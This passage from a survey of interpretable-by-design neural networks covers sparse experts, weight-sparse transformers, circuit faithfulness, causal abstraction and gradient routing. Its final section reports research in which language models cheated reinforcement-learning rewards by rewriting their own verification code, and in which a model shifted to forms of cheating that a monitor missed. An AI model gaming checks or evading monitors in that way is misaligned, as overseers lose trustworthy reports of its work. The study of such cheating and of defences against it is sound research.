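Ordinary experts account for nearly all of the improvement in coverage. Removing MoE-X's changes one at a time shows that ReLU accounts for most of the rest. On its own, ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The special router alone raised reconstruction only to 0.740. In the dense transformer, however, ReLU slightly lowered both coverage and reconstruction.

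On ordinary text, a small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a model with ordinary experts and 22.8 for GPT-2 small. MoE-X was slightly less accurate than the model with ordinary experts, which is the fair comparison because both used about 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 small used 124 million.

### Very many experts, and experts that write separately

Park and co-workers designed Monet (2024) to have experts so narrow that each covers a single concept. This requires a huge number of experts, and storing them separately would take too much memory. Factorized designs avoid this by building experts from shared halves. With two lists of 512 halves, each pairing of a half from one list with a half from the other is an expert, so 1,024 stored halves give 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The router also scores the halves instead of the pairs.

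Yang and colleagues suspect that this sharing explains Monet's low scores in the table. Raising the routing score of one half raises the routing scores of all 512 experts that contain it, so the experts cannot act independently. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the results in the table come from small chess models trained by the developers of a competing design. These results are a reason to doubt that having more experts automatically makes them more readable, but they are weak evidence about Monet on text.

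*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) gives each expert its own coordinate in the running vector. Ordinary experts all write to the same coordinates, where their outputs add up and mix. Each layer in the new design has 768 experts, and the router activates 38 of them per token. Each expert reads the whole running vector but returns a single number for its coordinate.

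To measure readability, a language model described what a coordinate responds to from 20 passages, then rated how well the description fitted 20 new ones. Some descriptions are vague enough to fit anything, so the score is

(r − q)/(1 − q)

where r is the rating for the right description and q the rating for a description of some other coordinate. If r is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the score is 0.5.

| Model | Prediction loss | Readability of its own coordinates | Readability of sparse autoencoder features |
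|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary experts | 2.22 | 0.268 | not tested |
| Separate coordinates | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The new model's own coordinates were slightly easier to describe than the features a sparse autoencoder found in the dense model. Ordinary experts predicted text much better than either alternative but were the hardest to interpret. They had a third more parameters than the new design and used about 3% more computation, but the gap in loss is large and is probably the main obstacle to adopting separate coordinates.

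Ordinary experts scored above the dense transformer in the chess study but below it here. Yang and colleagues examined neurons inside the experts, whereas Mankash and colleagues examined the sum of the experts' outputs. Neurons can be fairly specialised and still have their effects blended when the layer adds them up.

Changing the coordinates also changed the output. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". Adding seven of the values from that prompt to "A rectangle has four" changed the prediction from "sides" to "degrees". In a second experiment, a detector used 15 coordinates to identify requests about building explosives. When it found one, the program added seven values stored from an example of a refusal. The next word then began a refusal for 99 of 100 such requests and, wrongly, for 9 of 100 harmless ones. On the dense model, the same procedure produced refusals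 for two of the explosives requests and none of the harmless ones. The test covered only one kind of danger and only the first word of the reply. The separation between experts also holds only within a single layer's update, because attention and later layers can mix the coordinates again.

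## Transformers with most weights set to zero

An expert that writes to its own coordinate of the running vector still reads all the other coordinates, so a researcher who wants to know what activated it has to check hundreds or thousands of incoming weights. If it read only three coordinates, the researcher could look at those three, then at whatever writes to them, and work back to the input. Some researchers therefore train networks whose neurons have only a few connections each, either by adding a term to the loss that penalizes connections or by limiting the number of nonzero weights.

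### A charge for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, a paper from MIT, took the first approach and called it brain-inspired modular training. In an ordinary network, a neuron's place within its layer means nothing. Exchanging two neurons, along with their weights, changes neither the output nor the loss. In a brain, a long connection costs energy and space and delays the signal. The MIT researchers therefore gave every neuron a position on a plane, with each layer in its own row, and added the cost of the wiring to the loss:

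total loss = prediction loss + λ × (Σ length × |weight| + Σ row gap × |bias|)

The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus the gap between the rows. If the gap is 1, a weight of 0.5 between two neurons directly in line adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the penalty. The same weight between neurons three units apart horizontally adds 0.5 × 4 = 2. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking weights that contribute little, or by moving computation to neurons that are closer together.

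Gradient descent changes weights gradually and can't move a neuron to a different position, so long connections sometimes remain. Every 200 steps, the program takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another neuron in its row, choosing the swap that reduces the wiring cost most. The swaps don't change the function the network computes.

Drawings of the resulting networks show visible modules. In one task, the first output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and the second only on x₁ and x₃, and the network split into two separate halves. In another, the network had to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and the only active neuron in one of its layers closely tracked the sum under the square root.

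| Task | Without the charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts, error | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared terms, error | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula computed in steps, error | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe the drop in performance as modest. That is fair for the accuracies, but the errors on two of the formulas rose about eightfold and elevenfold, although from very low levels.

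A clear drawing of a network is also not enough to explain how it works. The network for modular addition had three modules, and removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers compare this to a majority vote, but in a plain majority vote two correct voters would still win without the third, so the modules must depend on one another more closely. All the experiments were small enough to run on a laptop processor, and the researchers left open whether the method would work on language models.

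### Keeping only the largest weights

In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, and applied it to transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the limit were two, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the program still updates it and keeps the new value if it is far enough from zero.

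Training starts with all weights in use. The number allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. A milder limit allows about a quarter of the activations at each point in a layer to be nonzero.

The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so a designer can make the model wider without increasing that number. The central idea of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) is to train a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Storing one concept across many coordinates would use up scarce connections, so training tends to store each concept in only a few coordinates.

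The researchers deliberately left one component dense, a table with a score for every pair of successive tokens. The model adds these scores to its logits. Anyone can read the table, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

### Twenty tasks and a way to isolate circuits

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string.

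For each task, the team looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They described this part as a circuit of nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the running vector. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

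The pruning method gives every node a switch. When a switch is off, the node stays frozen at its average activation over the training data, so it contributes a constant but carries no information about the current input. The program leaves the model's weights alone and trains the switches to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

A switch is either on or off, so it has no useful gradient, and the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The team ran the procedure 256 times for each pair of model and task to find good settings.

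### How one circuit closes a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for a bracket followed by a double quote, `("`, and a bracket followed by a single quote, `('`. Their embeddings mark the two kinds of quote in different coordinates of the running vector.

In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons read those coordinates. One is positive for both tokens, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it distinguishes double quotes from single quotes. Each neuron writes its result to a separate coordinate.

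In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends most to the token with the highest detector reading, which is the opening quote, and copies the type from there to the last token.

With invented numbers and a query of 5, the head would process `print("hello world` like this:

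| Token | Detector (key) | Type (value) | Score (5 × key) | Attention weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

The total, 0.98, raises the logit of the closing double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the type would be −1 and the total −0.98, which favours the closing single quote.

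Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also looked at these nodes on ordinary training data. The coordinate that the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a good example, and others show less clear patterns. Only 41 edges connect the two neurons and the head's key and value to the rest of the network, and nine of those edges belong to the circuit. The team is therefore optimistic that someone could work out the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

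### A circuit that predicts mistakes

In a second task, the model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, so it computes the average of an "open bracket" signal. A later head compares that average with a threshold.

Averaging works only for short texts. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. The threshold separates ten tokens with two open brackets, which average 0.2, from ten tokens with one, which average 0.1. But a nested list of 40 tokens with two open brackets averages only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The team could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment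 before it. The evidence for a circuit is much stronger when it predicts errors on new inputs than when it merely looks sensible.

It was also much harder to find. The channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the team left out have another 1,217. The team only partly explains the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to look up the type. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked these tasks because they seemed simple.

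### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on training text. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved its predictions and also shrank its circuits, because each neuron had fewer connections. However, the team could not keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

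The other obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both in training and in use. As with KANs, part of the problem is the hardware. On the H100, a common graphics processor, the circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. The faster circuits are inefficient when nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it.

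Leo Gao therefore wrote in his forum announcement of the paper that anyone is unlikely to train the most capable models this way. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao called the need to train a special model a downside, but one he accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader of the announcement, asked how the method would extend to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

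### Bridges to a dense model

Since dense models will stay much cheaper, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried using a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a dense one. They placed a "bridge" before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. The team trained the sparse model and the bridges together, with the loss

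token loss + translation error + mismatch (dense to sparse) + mismatch (sparse to dense)

For the first mismatch term, the program runs the dense model up to some layer, translates the activations and finishes in the sparse model. It then compares the resulting probabilities with those of the dense model alone. It computes the second term the same way, but starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Each run switches models only once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

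In one test, the team used sparse and dense models with four layers each. They found a coordinate in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, and gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They worked out what change to that coordinate would make the string look single-quoted, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a closing single quote then rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon instead of a line break, had a weaker effect.

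The team calls these results preliminary. Both edits suggest that a coordinate in the sparse model has a counterpart in the dense one, but they do not show that the dense model uses the same steps to determine the closing quote from the opening one.

### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

The 12-node circuit closes strings correctly when every other node is frozen, but as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the full model closes strings the same way. Their circuits do not fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, under which setting an irrelevant node to any value it has on ordinary text should not affect the result.

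*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) is a replication that tested how much this matters. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on a collection of simple stories. The main result mostly held up. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

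Drori then ran four tests of whether the circuits matched the full models:

**A nonsense task.** The ordinary task was to predict the pronoun in sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". In the nonsense version, the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, but it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task.

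In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes left after pruning were ones that respond to names.

Two nodes behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

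A circuit found by pruning can fail on sentences unlike those used to find it. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on these sentences and 81% when both people had the same gender, so it cannot have been relying on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

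A reply to the post explains how pruning can create behaviour that the full model lacks. Suppose that after a female name, one node adds 3 to the logit of "when" and another subtracts 3. The two cancel out in the full model, but if pruning deletes only the second, "when" becomes more likely.

Rescaling can also help a small circuit. Before computing the logits, the model rescales its running vector to a standard magnitude. Pruning reduces the vector's magnitude, so this step amplifies the output of the few remaining nodes. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

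Drori's tests set deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The tests therefore don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, and the bracket circuit has independent support from the errors it predicted in the full model. The tests do cast doubt on the 16-fold figure, which depends on pruning to find what each model uses. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training, and suggests checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a more faithful method.

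In another reply, a commenter praised the evidence that nodes change roles but was surprised that zeroing produced smaller circuits, because their own team had generally found the opposite. The commenter who explained the cancelling nodes had seen the same problem elsewhere and proposed a harder test, in which an adversarial program tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which unwanted nodes to delete and which to leave running. A circuit that depends on a convenient set of deletions would fail this test.

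*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained its own weight-sparse models at several levels of sparsity and reached the conclusion in its title.

### Describing one weight at a time

A researcher must choose a task before pruning a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) instead examines when each weight matters across all the text a model normally handles.

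The researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and measured how much its predictions changed at each token. They collected the places that accounted for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side, and gave them to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote a short description of what the places had in common and a small Python function to find such places. They generated 100 candidates for each weight and kept the best.

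To score a candidate, they removed the weight and then restored it only where the description applied. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restored the weight only where the description did not apply, and called the share repaired in this case the inverse. The score is

the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight at the described places lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A description of randomly chosen places would score at most about 0.5.

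For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the description "the current token is 'import' or 'from'" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

A description might fit only the text it came from, so the researchers tested it again on new text. In the strictest test, they scored it on ten further samples and required the average to be high and clearly above the level expected from noise. They applied all this to weights in the feed-forward layers of four models:

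| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Part of the gap between them is probably because single weights in a dense model rarely have much effect, which leaves little to describe. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

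The method also found details that a neuron's overall behaviour hides. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and several of its nine incoming weights handle numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. A weight in the quotation circuit matters only inside an open string, and the current token alone doesn't show whether a string is open. The best description based only on that token scored −0.98, while one that could also use a few earlier tokens scored 0.83.

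Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but their count includes the parameters set to zero, which do nothing. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no description that passed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, so a reader still has to work out what the weight contributes.

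### Attempts to lower the cost

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that sparse models are still limited in size and still require extra computation. Several groups have tried to get sparse parts without training a whole sparse model from scratch.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a finished dense model and replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

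W ≈ A × B

Multiplying by A and then by B passes the layer's inputs through a set of intermediate units. Each unit receives only the few inputs with nonzero entries in its column of A and contributes only to the few outputs with nonzero entries in its row of B. The program chooses A and B to reproduce the original layer's output on a small sample of text.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Training the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model they had trained to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. The first figure excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2, but anyone who already has a dense model doesn't need to repeat that training.

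The two models needed circuits of roughly the same size on two tasks. On two others, deleting the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly affected its performance or even improved it, while deleting the decomposed model's circuits hurt performance. This comparison is not a full test of OpenAI's method, because Yan and colleagues trained the sparse model themselves and left out the limit on activations. They also applied the decomposition to one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B. They warn that the units can interact and do not necessarily represent single concepts.

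*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also starts from trained models, but continues training them with a penalty on attention between tokens. The weights stay dense, but the resulting circuits use up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each feed-forward layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations pass anything on. They varied the layer width and the limit across 35 small models trained on children's stories. When they lowered the limit from 64 active neurons to eight, a layer had to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

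In a test of readability, a language model described a neuron and then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time for neurons in the main model and 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for random guessing. For a dense model as wide as the main one, it was right 66.7% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons.

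Their circuits are also small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the full model's probability for "eat". In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons did equally well, and the median was 12. But each circuit covers only one prompt. Korznikov and colleagues also set every neuron outside the circuit to zero, as Drori did, so they would have to rule out the same kind of cancellation before concluding that the full model uses only the neurons in the circuit.

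## Training a network towards a chosen internal structure

Weight sparsity leaves a network with fewer connections to examine, but training still determines what those connections compute. A designer can also keep a standard architecture and change the training signal so that the network learns to work in chosen steps or to store an ability in a chosen place. To train a network to work in chosen steps, the designer needs a way to test whether it uses those steps to reach its answers.

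### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others developed largely at Stanford, provides such a test. It compares a network with a short program for the same task. If changes inside the program have the same effects as matching changes inside the network, the program is a correct simplified account of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens studying a network this way to studying the weather or an economy, which also consist of huge numbers of small, interacting variables.

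Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it works like this:

s = x + y, answer = s + z

The researcher picks some units that may hold the partial sum s. They run the network on a "source" input, (4, 5, 6), and record the values of those units. They then run it on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3), overwrite the units with the recorded values and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. In the program, the same swap changes s from 3 to 9 and leaves z at 3, so the answer should be 12. Other results suggest that the units hold something else:

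| What the units hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The finished total | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

One match could be luck, so the researcher repeats the test on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the program's.

A network can fail this test even if all its ordinary answers are right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both its inputs are true. It has two hidden units, each meant to hold one input, and it answers "true" when they add up to more than 1. But each unit also depends slightly on the other input. When both inputs are true, the units are 0.5 and 0.55. Replacing the first unit with its value for (true, false) should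 make no difference, because the first input is true in both cases. But that value is 0.45, so the sum falls to exactly 1 and the answer becomes "false". The network gets all four possible inputs right but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps.

### Rewarding the network for passing

Interchange intervention training makes the test part of the loss:

total loss = task loss + error on the swapped runs

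In the addition example, the program supplies 12 as the correct answer for the swapped run. Training then adjusts both the weights that produced the partial sum in the source run and the weights that used it in the base run. One such update fixed the tiny network, which then passed all 32 swaps. If the error on swapped runs is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

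Geiger and colleagues tried the method on images made of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain corners of the training images, and the test images used those missing combinations.

| Training | Correct answers on test images | Swaps that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit | 0% | 20.5% |
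| Extra images made by exchanging corners | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, also predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The method did best, but only when the swaps could move a digit's internal state from one corner to another. When swaps were limited to the same corner, accuracy on the test images was 0.09%. Moving digits between corners trains the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears, which is most of what the test requires. Swapping corners of the images themselves did nearly as well.

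A task that compares sentences gives better evidence that the method changes how a network works. BERT, a pretrained language model, classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Training on extra examples made its answers perfect, but it still failed most swaps. With interchange intervention training, its accuracy and its success rate on swaps were both close to 100%, as long as the researchers placed the variable in the sixth layer or later. The results were much weaker on a task that involved following commands in a grid world. On action sequences of a new length, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 10.2%, or to 25.8% when the model was also trained to predict the program's variables directly.

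The designer has to know a suitable program beforehand, and nobody has one for predicting the next word of an arbitrary text. The designer also has to decide which units should hold each variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, warns that different choices can give different results. Software such as *pyvene* (2024) makes the swaps easy to set up.

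### How flexible an alignment can be

In a trained network, a variable may lie along a direction that spans many units, like the colours after the triangle turned by 30 degrees. Geiger and co-workers later developed distributed alignment search to find such directions. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a learned matrix rotates the layer's activations, the researcher swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and the inverse matrix rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix so that the outputs after the swap match the program's as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

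The definition of causal abstraction allows maps other than rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, any program for a task fits any network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the program's steps.

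The flexible map can do the computation that the network is supposed to do, such as the adding in the addition example. Since every input leaves a distinct state, the map can identify both inputs in a swap, calculate the program's answer and produce a state that makes the network output it.

In experiments, training found such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish two orders of names, as a simple program for the task would. With a flexible map, the results of the swaps matched the program's perfectly, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With rotations, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model that had learned the task.

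One reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly, which suggests it had memorised the names. Their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. They accept that generalisation should matter in judging these maps.

Another option is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the choice of which maps count as evidence in its account of what it means for a network to carry out a computation. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, so using only rotations may miss little in those models. Small recurrent networks, however, store sequences in a clearly non-linear way.

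Rotations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In the addition example, suppose a layer already holds the total, s + z, in one unit, and a second unit holds s − z, which no later layer uses. Half the sum of the two units is s, and half their difference is z. A linear map can therefore swap s alone, and for the inputs above, the first unit becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The test succeeds, although the rest of the network uses only the total. More flexible maps increase the risk, but *Parasite Features* still recommends trying them when simple ones fail, because a variable that a linear map misses may be present in another form.

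These objections are weaker against interchange intervention training as Geiger and colleagues first used it. In that version, the designer chooses the units before training and uses no learned map, so agreement on the swaps has to come from changes to the network itself.

### Sending updates to chosen parts

Gradient routing needs labels on the data instead of a program for the task. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that people might be able to make a network safer by controlling a few critical properties, such as where it stores hazardous knowledge, without understanding the whole network.

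The network computes its output in the ordinary way. When the training program works backwards to find out how to change the weights, it multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask that depends on the example:

gradient passed back = mask × ordinary gradient

A mask of 1 lets the update through and 0 blocks it. A designer can, for example, let texts about viruses change only a reserved group of neurons. Deleting those neurons after training should remove what the model learned from those texts.

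In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter transformer and chose one coordinate of its running vector to represent the word "California". Wherever "California" was the next word, they blocked the gradient through every other coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with the chosen coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not applied this blocking to those words. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

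Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Once the reserved part has learned something useful, it also reduces the error on related examples that nobody labelled, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. This would give routing an advantage over removing dangerous texts from the training data, since a filter has no effect on the texts it misses.

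A test on children's stories supported this. The aim was to remove a model's knowledge of stories that mentioned trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of that knowledge than training from scratch without the labelled stories, but it also made the model worse on other stories.

In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The effect of deleting these neurons was not selective, as the loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so the remaining effect was selective.

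In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere improved the method. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the model learned to work without it. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole model.

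After deletion, the model was worse at biology than models that were trained on filtered data and had the same loss on general topics. This was true even for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training. Retraining the model to its original level on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had "unlearned" biology through a standard post-training method needed only 13 million.

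Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved part, using a model trained on English and Spanish stories. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage was lower in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters. The researchers measured prediction loss rather than dangerous capabilities, and they expect a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

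*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several kinds of knowledge. Each layer has a large core and small extra modules, and each module learns from one kind of labelled data. A developer can switch the modules on or off for different users. A single training run approximates five models trained on separately filtered data.

### Cheating that a monitor only partly detects

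In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can use a monitor to detect cheating and reduce the reward when it occurs, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a monitor to decide which neurons each answer updates. Their method, GRAFT, adds two groups of neurons to a frozen language model. Answers that the monitor flags update only one of them, the "forget" group, at double strength. Other answers update both groups. Developers delete the forget group after training. A flag does not change an answer's reward, so evading the monitor does not increase the model's reward.

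In the main test, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned a solution along with the code that checked it, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped doing this but deleted a rule from the check in about 26% of cases, which the monitor did not detect. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of cases during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the forget group. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both groups learned from every answer, the model still cheated in about 22% of cases after the researchers deleted one group, so most of the reduction in cheating came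 from the routing.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding records. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest records cheated on roughly 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment used one training run per method.

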